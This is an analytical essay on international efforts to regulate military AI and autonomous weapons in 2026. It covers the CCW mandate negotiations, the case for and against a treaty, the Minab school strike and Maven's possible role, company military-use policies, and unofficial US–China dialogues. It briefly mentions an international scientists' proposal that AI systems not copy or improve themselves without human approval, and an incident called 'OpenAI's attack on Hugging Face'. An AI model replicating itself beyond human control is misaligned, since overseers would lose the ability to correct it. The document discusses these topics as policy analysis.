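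| Time | What countries would do | What they would produce |
|---|---|---|
| 23 October | Negotiate, for 15 days a year | A draft protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Negotiate" or "consider and formulate" | A "protocol", or "instrument or instruments" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate | A "framework protocol" that would mainly "specify" and "codify" existing law |
| Friday night | Negotiate | A protocol, then an instrument with binding and non-binding elements |
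| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus" | An instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus" | An instrument |

The first row shows a proposal by Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was to chair the relevant committee. He had already given the seven countries' plan an extra year, presumably to make it easier for opponents to accept. A clear majority backed his version early in the week. By Thursday all its main provisions were in square brackets, which diplomats use to mark disputed wording.

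Supporters of a treaty then made one concession after another. By 2:00 on Saturday they had given up any promise that the result would be binding. Russia still objected, reportedly to the terms "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". An hour and a half later both terms were gone. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* that a Brazilian diplomat told Politico the countries that wanted rules feared leaving with nothing. Stop Killer Robots had told its allies to reject anything less than a protocol, so their decision to accept less also shows the limits of its influence over them.

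Independent reporting supports the main points of Løvold's account. Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026) covers the opening dispute over observers. According to The Straits Times' *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (2026), negotiators were considering a non-binding deal by Friday. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press story, confirms that countries agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 without committing to binding rules. Løvold is the main source for the hour-by-hour sequence of drafts and Russia's objections to particular words, and Løvold's own sources were probably delegates on the losing side.

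His conclusion that Russia and the United States "got what they had sought" is too strong in the case of the United States. NPR's *Killer robots: U.N. talks fall short of hopes for legally binding rules* (2026) reports that the United States had proposed five years of discussion about voluntary guidelines. It got a two-year deadline and a text that could still become binding.

### What "elaborate" commits countries to

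According to Jurist, the final document gives the expert group 2027 and 2028 to draft the instrument and recommend whether it should be a binding protocol or a non-binding framework. Countries will then choose between the two. Campaigners called the result a "nothing burger" and a "watered-down mandate", while the conference's Swiss president, Julien Thöni, defended it as a "significant step forward".

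Comparing it with earlier mandates helps to judge between them:

| Year | Task | Object |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | "Consider proposals and elaborate, by consensus" | "Possible measures" |
| 2023 | "Further consider and formulate, by consensus" | "A set of elements of an instrument" |
| 2026 | "Elaborate, by consensus" | "An instrument" |

The 2021 wording comes from a CCW (2022) report and the 2023 wording from a CCW (2025) report. Over five years the group's task has moved from measures to parts of an instrument and then to a whole instrument. Thöni is right that this is progress, but at this pace campaigners have reason to worry that the weapons will be widespread before the rules are ready.

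The words "elaborate" and "instrument" leave room for a treaty. In 2019 the General Assembly set up a committee, at Russia's suggestion, to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and the UN adopted that treaty in 2024. The CCW's binding 2003 protocol on explosive remnants of war came from a mandate to negotiate an "instrument". The serious obstacle is the phrase "by consensus", which was in every mandate and allows Russia or any other member to block the final text in 2028.

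### Who opposed binding rules

Campaigners often name Russia, the United States and Israel together, but the three behaved differently.

Russia did the most to obstruct the talks. It argues that existing law already governs autonomous weapons and that any discussion must balance humanitarian concerns with countries' defence interests. It also fought over procedure, and its chief delegate reportedly said Moscow had given no instructions allowing negotiations of any kind.

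The United States opposed a treaty but was willing to discuss voluntary guidelines, and it sided against Russia over observers' right to speak. It has its own policy on autonomous weapons, and in 2023 it launched a political declaration on military AI that dozens of countries have endorsed. American officials can therefore claim to favour responsible use without accepting a legal limit.

Israel voted against the UN resolutions in 2025 and 2026, and NPR lists it among the countries reluctant to accept binding rules. Published accounts of the final night don't describe Israel as blocking anything. It didn't need to, because under consensus one country's objection prevents agreement even if other opponents say nothing.

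This makes the record misleading about every country except the one that objects. Nobody can tell whether the United States would have accepted the word "negotiate" if Russia had. Two EU diplomats told Politico that Britain, South Korea, Japan and Turkey also resisted binding rules. None of those four had voted against the UN resolution three weeks earlier. France wanted a document with binding and non-binding parts, and Germany preferred an "international instrument" to a binding protocol. Opposition was therefore wider than the five votes against the resolution suggested, and because Russia objected, several governments did not have to explain their own positions.

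### The case against a treaty

Opponents' main legal argument is that existing law suffices. The laws of war already require armies to distinguish civilians from soldiers, to avoid attacks that would do excessive harm to civilians, and to take precautions. A weapon that can't be used within these rules is illegal, whether or not it is autonomous. This argument shaped the drafts in Geneva. By Thursday evening, the proposed protocol would mainly have clarified or codified existing law, adding new rules only "where necessary".

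Most governments at the conference replied that these laws were written on the assumption that people would choose the targets. Georgia Hinds, a legal adviser at the Red Cross, told NPR that a commander remains responsible for the lawful use of force and that "you cannot hold a machine accountable". Her first point partly supports the other side, because it means the law already makes somebody responsible. But war crimes generally require intent or knowledge, so if a weapon does something its commander could not have foreseen, a court might find that civilians died unlawfully and have nobody to convict. A treaty could close this gap by forbidding weapons whose effects their users can't predict.

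The second objection is that nobody can define the weapons. A broad definition would include the guns that ships have carried for decades to shoot down incoming missiles automatically, and few people want to ban those. China has proposed a ban so narrow that it would cover hardly any real weapons, because it applies only to those that nobody can switch off once they have started and that meet several other conditions.

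Definitions have become less of a problem. *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, December 2025), the expert group's draft, characterises the weapons as combinations of weapons and other technology that "can identify, select, and engage a target" without human intervention. The agreement was only provisional, and the experts noted that "nothing has reached consensus until everything has reached consensus". A broad definition is workable if the treaty doesn't ban every weapon it covers. The Red Cross has proposed such a treaty since 2021. It would ban weapons that are too unpredictable and those designed to attack people. Other weapons, such as missile defences on ships, could stay, but with limits on, for example, their targets, the area they cover and how long they operate.

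The objection that a treaty could not be verified is harder to answer. Two drones with the same hardware may differ only in whether their software waits for a person's approval before attacking, and an army could change that with an update after an inspection. Campaigners can point out that the 1995 ban on blinding lasers has no inspections either, and that armies have largely respected it. But those lasers did little that other weapons couldn't. The temptation to cheat would be much greater with autonomous weapons, because an army gains a great deal if its drones can finish an attack alone when jamming cuts them off from their operators.

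The last objection is that autonomous weapons might save lives. In a 2018 paper for the expert group, the United States argued that better sensors and guidance could help armies hit the right target and spare civilians. A machine also doesn't panic or take revenge. Hinds replies that letting an algorithm decide who dies is wrong in itself, and "not something that you can fix with better technology". Accuracy figures won't change the minds of people who share that view, although survey experiments suggest that they would persuade many members of the public.

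Campaigners also make the more practical point that nobody has shown the weapons would be more accurate in a real war, where the enemy is trying to deceive them. Even if the best ones were more accurate, cheap copies might not be. Anna Hehir of the Future of Life Institute told NPR that some autonomous weapons are easy to buy or make, including for criminals. A treaty between governments wouldn't bind criminals, but it could lead countries to control the sale of the software and parts.

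### Whether to leave the CCW

A week before the conference ended, Grete Herlofson, who leads the Norwegian Red Cross, urged Norway and other countries to prepare a "parallel process" outside the CCW. Løvold reached the same conclusion after it ended. Both have in mind the two earlier treaties that NGOs and friendly governments got this way after the CCW disappointed them.

| | Landmines | Cluster munitions |
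|---|---|---|
| Disappointing result in the CCW | 1996 | 2006 |
| Government that took the lead | Canada | Norway |
| Countries adopted a treaty | 1997 | 2008 |
| Members in 2026 | About 160 | About 110 |
| Major military powers outside | United States, Russia, China, India, Pakistan, Israel, South Korea | The same seven, plus Turkey, Brazil and Ukraine |

In 1996, CCW members agreed to only modest limits on landmines. That October, Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, surprised other governments by inviting them back to Ottawa to sign a complete ban within about a year. The International Campaign to Ban Landmines, which six NGOs had founded in 1992, took part in the negotiations, supplied expertise and brought survivors to meet the delegates. Negotiators could decide by a two-thirds vote. The United States asked for exceptions, including one for Korea, and stayed out when the negotiators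 refused. Over 120 countries signed, and the campaign shared the 1997 Nobel Peace Prize with its coordinator, Jody Williams.

In 1997 supporters kept a strong text and lost the support of the United States. In Geneva in 2026, they gave up most of the text but still got no firm commitment from Russia.

NGOs clearly influenced both treaties. They put the harm on the agenda, helped draft the rules and have monitored compliance ever since. But neither treaty would have existed without a government willing to host the talks and risk annoying its allies. No government had publicly taken on that role for autonomous weapons by early December 2026.

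The treaties also did some good. Members have destroyed more than 55 million stored landmines. Recorded casualties from mines and other explosive remnants fell from about 25 a day in 1999 to about nine a day in 2013, though other causes, such as the end of several wars, contributed. The treaties also put some pressure on countries that had not joined. The United States stopped using landmines almost entirely for decades, and the last American manufacturer of cluster munitions, Textron, stopped making them in 2016.

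The pressure weakened during the war in Ukraine. Russia and Ukraine have both used cluster munitions since 2022, and the United States sent Ukraine cluster munitions in 2023 and landmines in 2024. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland have since left the landmine treaty because they fear Russia. Autonomous weapons matter most in this kind of war, between well-equipped armies, so a treaty without Russia might lose members when it was needed.

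Software further weakens the comparison with landmines. Observers can count mines and watch soldiers blow them up, but a country can't prove that it has deleted every copy of a program. Mines were also an old weapon that many generals thought they could do without, whereas armies are still discovering what autonomy can do for them. Finally, mine injuries have an obvious cause, but after a drone strike investigators may be unable to tell from the wreckage whether a person or a program picked the target.

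Other parts of the comparison are more convincing. A treaty could regulate how armies use the weapons instead of trying to eliminate the software. Arms companies in member countries would have to design their products to comply, and they sell to non-members too. Allies who fight together would need common rules, which might affect the United States even if it never joined.

A treaty's effect would depend largely on countries in the middle. Britain and Japan joined both earlier treaties, though Britain dropped its objections to the cluster munitions ban only during the final conference in 2008. Both countries resisted binding rules on autonomous weapons in Geneva. If they, France and Germany joined a treaty, arms makers would have to pay attention to it. A treaty made up mostly of countries that don't build such weapons would do little beyond setting an example.

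The October resolution asked the CCW to negotiate, so the 163 countries that voted for it have not agreed to negotiate anywhere else. The new mandate also gives hesitant governments a respectable reason to wait until 2028. Campaigners who want to leave the CCW must persuade these governments that two more years of talks in Geneva will end the same way as before. Their best argument is the decision to keep the consensus rule.

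## Monitoring military AI and unofficial talks between rival states

Most military AI now in use would fall outside a treaty on autonomous weapons, because a person still approves each strike. The software sorts intelligence, suggests targets and helps plan attacks. Civil society organisations try to find out what part it plays in civilian deaths, and they monitor the companies that supply it. A few also host private talks between experts from rival states, partly in the hope that those states will agree on limits before a crisis.

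### How investigators study secret software

Outsiders almost never see targeting software or its logs, so they have to infer its role from other evidence.

Airwars, a British non-profit, records the date and place of each reported attack, who probably carried it out and how many civilians died. These records can show whether deaths rose after an army adopted an AI system, but not whether the system contributed to a particular strike. Governments sometimes later acknowledge the deaths. Airwars' *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes* (2026) describes a Pentagon report on two attacks in Yemen in 2025. The Pentagon published the report after Airwars had documented the whole bombing campaign, but Congress requires it to, so the timing doesn't prove that Airwars' records caused the admission.

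Satellite images and videos can show what a building was used for, when its use changed and what hit it. They may prove that an army had the wrong information, but that information could have come from an analyst, an old database or an AI model.

Procurement files show what an army bought, when, and for how much. In May 2024 the US Army awarded Palantir, a data analysis company, a contract worth up to $480 million for the Maven Smart System, which combines intelligence feeds and helps plan strikes. A contract like this shows that the army has the tool but not whether anyone used it on a given day.

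Soldiers know most about how people use military AI, including details that satellite images can't show. In April 2024 the Israeli-Palestinian magazine *+972* interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers about Lavender, a system that rated how likely men in Gaza were to belong to an armed group. One said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly checking that the target was a man. The Israeli army denied using AI to identify militants and called Lavender a database for cross-checking intelligence. Anonymous soldiers may have seen only part of an operation and may prefer to blame a machine.

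### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern town of Minab. UN investigators said at least 156 people were killed, most of them children. Iranian state media reported 168 deaths.

Human Rights Watch (2026) published its analysis a week later. Its researchers compared about 40 satellite images from the previous 25 years, which show that the school had once been part of a naval compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. In 2016 a new wall separated the school from the compound, and the school got its own street entrance. By August 2017 the yard had a football pitch. Damage to separate buildings, some with small round holes where munitions had entered, pointed to accurate guided weapons rather than a stray missile.

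Amnesty International (2026) reached people who knew the town and analysed 28 videos and 30 photographs with help from a forensic pathologist. Neither group could speak directly to witnesses, largely because Iran had shut down the internet.

Other investigators identified the weapon as a Tomahawk cruise missile. Just Security, a website on national security law, notes that the United States is the only country in the war known to have them. In September, a UN fact-finding mission concluded that the school was the intended point of impact. YAC News' *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes in strikes on Minab* (2026) adds that missiles hit the school twice, the second time on the upper floor, where children had moved after the first strike. The mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks, according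 to AP's *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*. The White House rejected the report.

Somebody therefore aimed at the building, though they may not have known it was a school. The physical evidence that it was targeted is strong, even though the UN mission found seven impacts across the school and base and Human Rights Watch found at least eight. But it can't show whether AI played any part.

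Nearly everything known about how the United States chose the target comes from officials talking to reporters. On 11 March The New York Times (2026) described a preliminary military inquiry that traced the mistake to outdated information. According to The Decoder, an analyst had recorded changes at the site in 2019, but in a tool that wasn't connected to the main target database. In July, sources told CNN that senior commanders had bypassed warnings about old intelligence for the sake of "expediency" (Cohen, in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*).

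Accounts differ on AI's role in the strike. In March, former military officials and people familiar with the campaign blamed human analysts, according to *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026). The compound had probably been on a list the military compiled over decades. A computer comparing old and new satellite images might have caught the mistake. By September, Bloomberg's sources in the Pentagon's unpublished inquiry were listing over-reliance on AI among several causes.

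Erfan (2026), in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, summarises Bloomberg's findings. Maven had reduced hours of work to minutes, and some staff reportedly expected it to flag stale intelligence, but it did not. The Pentagon had also cut the regional command's team for preventing civilian harm from ten people to one, and nobody from that team reviewed the site. Erfan's headline is too strong, since the Pentagon has published no conclusion and the officials named AI as only one of the causes. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) also relays Bloomberg's claim that Maven recommended the site.

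These accounts could all be true. It is plausible, though unproven, that human analysts mislabelled the site years earlier, Maven passed the error on, and hurried reviewers assumed the software would have caught it. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) places the warnings inside the Pentagon's "target-development platform". If that platform was part of Maven, people ignored warnings displayed in the software, but if it was separate, Maven's users may never have seen a warning.

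Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data" and that nothing showed its software was at fault. After the strike, Palantir added a feature to Maven that rechecks the intelligence behind a target for inconsistencies. This suggests that Maven could have had such a check earlier, though adding it isn't an admission of guilt.

Maven also used Anthropic's Claude to summarise documents. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that he didn't know what role Claude had played, but that the use hadn't broken company policy because a human makes the final decision (The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (2026)). Human approval means little if the human can't check the target properly. The United States struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or one every 86 seconds. That rate gives an idea of the pressure,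 though it isn't the time spent on each target, because many people shared the work and had prepared some targets long before.

Nobody outside the inquiry knows whether Maven recommended the school, whether Claude processed any document about it, or who saw the warnings. Investigators could probably establish most of this from the system's logs. Amnesty International has asked them to examine how the military may have used AI at each step, from gathering intelligence to choosing targets. According to Cohen, the investigators submitted their findings in April. Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) relays a Bloomberg report that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's advisers wanted to keep the findings closed until after the November elections. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that the findings were still unpublished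 on 26 November.

Human rights groups probably didn't influence the military's private view of who hit the school, because its first reviews pointed to the United States within a week, around the time Human Rights Watch published. But the groups gave the public evidence it could check while President Donald Trump was suggesting that Iran had hit its own school.

### AI-supported targeting in Gaza, Syria and Somalia

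In September 2024, Human Rights Watch published a study of four digital tools that Israel used in Gaza, including Lavender. One tool tracked phones to estimate how many people had left each area. The group pointed out that phone masts give only a rough location and that many people in Gaza had no power to charge a phone. An officer who relied on the tool could therefore think an area was nearly empty when families were still there. The study helps identify ways the tools could fail, but it doesn't show how many people died because of such failures.

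Airwars has tried to measure the effect of Maven's early image-recognition software. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) describes a US attack near the Syrian village of Barisha in 2019. The software detected a vehicle that people had missed, and the ground commander called in a strike, which killed two farm workers and tore off the arm of a third, Barakat. The military rejected Barakat's claim that the strike had harmed civilians. The software's role became public only in 2026, through a book by the journalist Katrina Manson. On this account, the software correctly detected the vehicle, and people made the fatal judgment about who was in it.

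For Somalia, Airwars compared two years of suspected US strikes on either side of December 2017, when Maven's AI arrived. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) gives the figures:

| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, at least | 25 | 79 |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes that reportedly harmed civilians | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

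If the number of deaths per strike had stayed the same, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. So roughly 35 of the 54 additional deaths came from more frequent strikes and 19 from deadlier ones. Maven could have contributed to both, since software that finds more targets makes more strikes possible. But Trump had loosened the rules for strikes in part of Somalia earlier that year, which could also explain both changes.

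The figures don't support the claim that AI made strikes safer, but they can't prove it made them more dangerous. A fairer test would compare strikes that used Maven with similar ones from the same months that didn't, but only the Pentagon has that information. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that armies need to check the results of operations involving AI to know whether the tools help. He also said that armies rarely ask for features that protect civilians, so suppliers don't provide them.

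### Companies' military policies and the Anthropic dispute

Companies' rules on military use are easier to study than strikes, because outsiders can compare the old and new versions. Several leading companies relaxed their rules within about a year:

- In January 2024, OpenAI dropped its ban on "military and warfare" uses, though it kept one on developing weapons. The Intercept noticed the change.
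- In November 2024, Meta allowed US defence agencies and their contractors to use its Llama models, despite its general ban on military use.
- In February 2025, Google removed its promise not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that breaks international norms.

Google had made that promise in 2018, after thousands of employees protested against its work on Project Maven. More than 1,000 academics supported them in a letter organised by the International Committee for Robot Arms Control. Google let its Maven contract lapse, a victory for the protesters, but Palantir took over the work and Google's promise lasted less than seven years. The AI Safety Index has an indicator on military use, but a low grade harms a company much less than losing a defence contract.

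By 2026 the Pentagon wanted the remaining restrictions removed. In January, Hegseth ordered officials to write the right to "any lawful use" into AI contracts. Anthropic, whose Claude was already running on classified networks, refused to drop two limits. According to Coda Story, it wouldn't let Claude power fully autonomous weapons or carry out mass surveillance of people in the United States.

The Pentagon argued that a private company shouldn't have a veto over lawful military operations. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that the Pentagon's technology chief asked Amodei whether the military could use Claude to help shoot down a nuclear missile heading for the United States. A defence official claimed that Amodei in effect told the Pentagon to call the company. Anthropic denied this and said it had agreed to allow missile defence.

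Anthropic argued that today's models are too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons and that the law has not kept up with the technology. For example, agencies can legally buy Americans' location and browsing data, which AI could turn into a detailed profile of almost anyone. "Lawful use" therefore permits a lot that voters might object to. But the Pentagon has a point that elected governments, rather than companies, should normally set such limits. Limits in a company's contract also last only until either side ends it.

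On 27 February, the day before the Minab strike, Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products and gave the Pentagon six months to phase them out. Hegseth said he would label the company a supply chain risk, a measure intended mainly for suppliers that might help a foreign adversary. Anthropic sued in March.

The American Civil Liberties Union and the Center for Democracy and Technology filed a court brief supporting Anthropic, and the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and the Cato Institute joined another. The groups mainly argued that the government was punishing the company for its opinions. This was a sensible choice, because the US Constitution protects speech but doesn't limit how autonomous weapons can be. However, a victory for Anthropic on those grounds wouldn't set any limit on military AI.

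In late March Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, temporarily blocked the measures in the case before her. She mentioned an outside brief that had called them "attempted corporate murder", so she paid attention to at least one of the briefs. But Anthropic's own lawyers had made the main arguments, and she might well have ruled the same way without the outside briefs. In April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a related measure while it considered the company's challenge.

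OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of Trump's order. After criticism from users, employees and legal experts, it added an explicit ban on deliberate domestic surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted that the rushed deal had looked "opportunistic and sloppy". The timing and Altman's admission are good evidence that the criticism changed the contract, though no single group can claim the credit.

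An earlier investigation had an even clearer effect. In August 2025, *+972*, *Local Call* and the Guardian reported that an Israeli intelligence unit was storing huge numbers of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's servers. Microsoft investigated, found evidence supporting parts of the story and cut off some of the unit's services in September. Microsoft's president publicly thanked the Guardian. The journalists had internal documents and sources, and Microsoft had an enforceable rule against mass surveillance of civilians. In the Minab case, the public has no comparable documents, and Anthropic says nobody broke its rules.

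### How unofficial talks work

A track 2 dialogue between experts from rival states usually goes through these steps:

1. A think tank or university finds a partner in the other country, raises money and invites former officials, retired officers and scientists.
2. Participants agree not to reveal who said what. They may then work through a crisis on paper, such as an AI-controlled drone crossing a border by mistake.
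3. They look for wording that both sides could accept.
4. Each side briefs its own government, which may send back questions.
5. An official uses the idea in a speech, a draft or formal talks.

Officials tolerate these meetings because they carry little risk and don't commit anyone. A government can find out how its rival would react to a proposal, and deny any connection to the talks if they go badly. The meetings can also continue when official contact breaks down, as it did in August 2022, when China suspended several military talks over US House Speaker Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan.

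The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and Tsinghua University in Beijing have run a dialogue on AI and national security since 2019. John Allen, a retired US general, and Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, led it in its early years. Participants have discussed which targets and data should be off limits to military AI, and in 2024 they published a joint glossary. Without shared definitions, negotiators can agree on a sentence containing the word "autonomous" and mean different things by it.

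The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) bring together leading scientists, including the Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao. The scientists publish statements after their meetings, so outsiders can trace how their wording is later used. In Beijing in March 2024, they proposed that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself "without explicit human approval and assistance". Two months later, ministers at a summit in Seoul warned about AI that replicates and adapts "without explicit human approval or permission".

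The match suggests that the dialogue may have influenced the Seoul statement, especially since Bengio was leading an international scientific report for the same series of summits. But researchers had been discussing self-copying AI for at least a year, and officials could have taken the idea from them. China also did not sign the statement, although the dialogue was meant to bring Chinese and Western positions together.

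There is stronger evidence that unofficial talks influenced a government in a much older case, the Pugwash Conferences, which have brought together scientists from rival states since 1957. At a meeting in London in September 1962, American and Soviet participants proposed sealed automatic stations that could detect underground nuclear tests. That December the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered President John F. Kennedy three such stations on Soviet territory. Khrushchev very probably got the idea from the scientists, because it was specific and recent and came from a known meeting. The offer still didn't lead to an agreement on underground tests, which the 1963 test ban treaty left out.

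### Did unofficial talks lead to the 2024 nuclear statement?

In Lima on 16 November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Supporters of track 2 often point to this statement as a success, since experts from both countries had discussed the subject for years. The public record makes it possible to check part of that claim:

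| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| March 2021 | A US government commission recommends making this commitment and seeking the same from Russia and China |
| 2022 | The United States, Britain and France commit to human control |
| February 2023 | The United States includes it in a draft declaration on military AI, but later removes it |
| May 2024 | A US official publicly urges China and Russia to match the three countries' commitment; American and Chinese officials discuss AI in Geneva |
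| September 2024 | A summit text in Seoul includes human control over nuclear weapons; China doesn't endorse it |
| November 2024 | Xi agrees to the principle |

The American position was official policy at least two years before Lima, so the experts can't take much credit for it unless they influenced the 2021 commission. China's decision needs more explanation, since it agreed in November after declining to endorse a similar text in September. Unofficial talks may have convinced Chinese experts that the commitment wasn't a trap. But Xi gave up little by agreeing if China never planned to let a computer launch its missiles, and the agreement gave him something to announce at his last meeting with Biden. He may also have preferred a deal with Washington to a text that other countries had written.

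The evidence for track 2 influence is therefore weak. A Chinese official's account, or a memo that cited one of the dialogues, would make it much stronger. The statement is narrower than the 2022 American policy, which covered actions critical to both informing and carrying out the president's decision. Under the statement, a leader could keep full control over the launch and still act on a false alarm from an AI warning system.

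### Official talks in 2026

After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a regular AI dialogue with China and a channel for AI incidents, according to Axios. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) that Trump said the two had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China's account called for AI to stay "always under human control". US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent went further, telling reporters that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America found no such agreement in the written statements released after the talks.

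It is hard to find a documented link between these talks and a particular unofficial dialogue. Experts have long suggested an incident channel, but officials could easily have thought of it themselves, since Washington and Moscow have had a nuclear hotline since 1963. The AI incidents of that summer, including OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face, also gave both governments an obvious reason to want one. If unofficial experts had an influence, it is more likely to appear in the details, such as which incidents each side must report and how quickly.

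Governments have also tried to agree on broader principles at the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). Civil society groups, companies and academics attend alongside officials, with far more access than observers get in the UN talks on autonomous weapons. At the first summit, in The Hague in 2023, about 60 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed a call to action. A similar number supported a more detailed text in Seoul in 2024, but China did not. In A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed the final document, and neither the United States nor China did.

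REAIM also led to an international commission of experts, with The Hague Centre for Strategic Studies, a Dutch think tank, as its secretariat. The commission published its advice in September 2025, well before the Spanish summit. Outside groups thus had plenty of opportunity to contribute, but the two leading AI powers still did not sign.

### Criticisms of unofficial talks

Secrecy makes it hard to hold the organisers to account. A think tank can hint to its donors that it influenced a summit, and nobody can check. Participants reply that a Chinese scholar who criticised official policy in public could lose access to officials or worse, and that Americans also speak more freely in private. These reasons justify hiding who said what, but not who pays for the meetings or which proposals the group agreed on. IDAIS, for example, publishes its proposals.

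Membership is narrow too. Former officials and well-known scientists from two countries discuss weapons that may kill people in a third, and nobody from Minab or Gaza is likely to take part. Organisers can fairly say that a small group whose members know one another is more likely to find a compromise, and that the aim is to reach the governments with the most dangerous weapons. But such a group may also concentrate on a possible nuclear war and neglect faulty targeting that already kills civilians. Inviting investigators from groups such as Airwars to present their findings would help without making the talks much larger.

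The most serious objection is that governments use the talks as cover, pointing to friendly meetings while building the weapons under discussion. They can also use the talks to learn what the other side is worried about. The Chinese participants usually work for institutions that answer to the state. They may only repeat the official line, but this is a smaller problem than it seems because they can also take messages back to the government. Fu Ying was valuable to the Brookings dialogue partly because of her years in the foreign ministry.

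Whether the talks help governments deflect pressure for arms control depends on what would happen without them. There is little sign that China or the United States would build fewer weapons if the few dozen experts involved stopped meeting. The risk is greater if a government offers unofficial talks in place of official ones, because the experts can't promise anything on its behalf. Organisers could guard against this by setting a deadline for an official answer to a proposal, and publishing the proposal if none comes.
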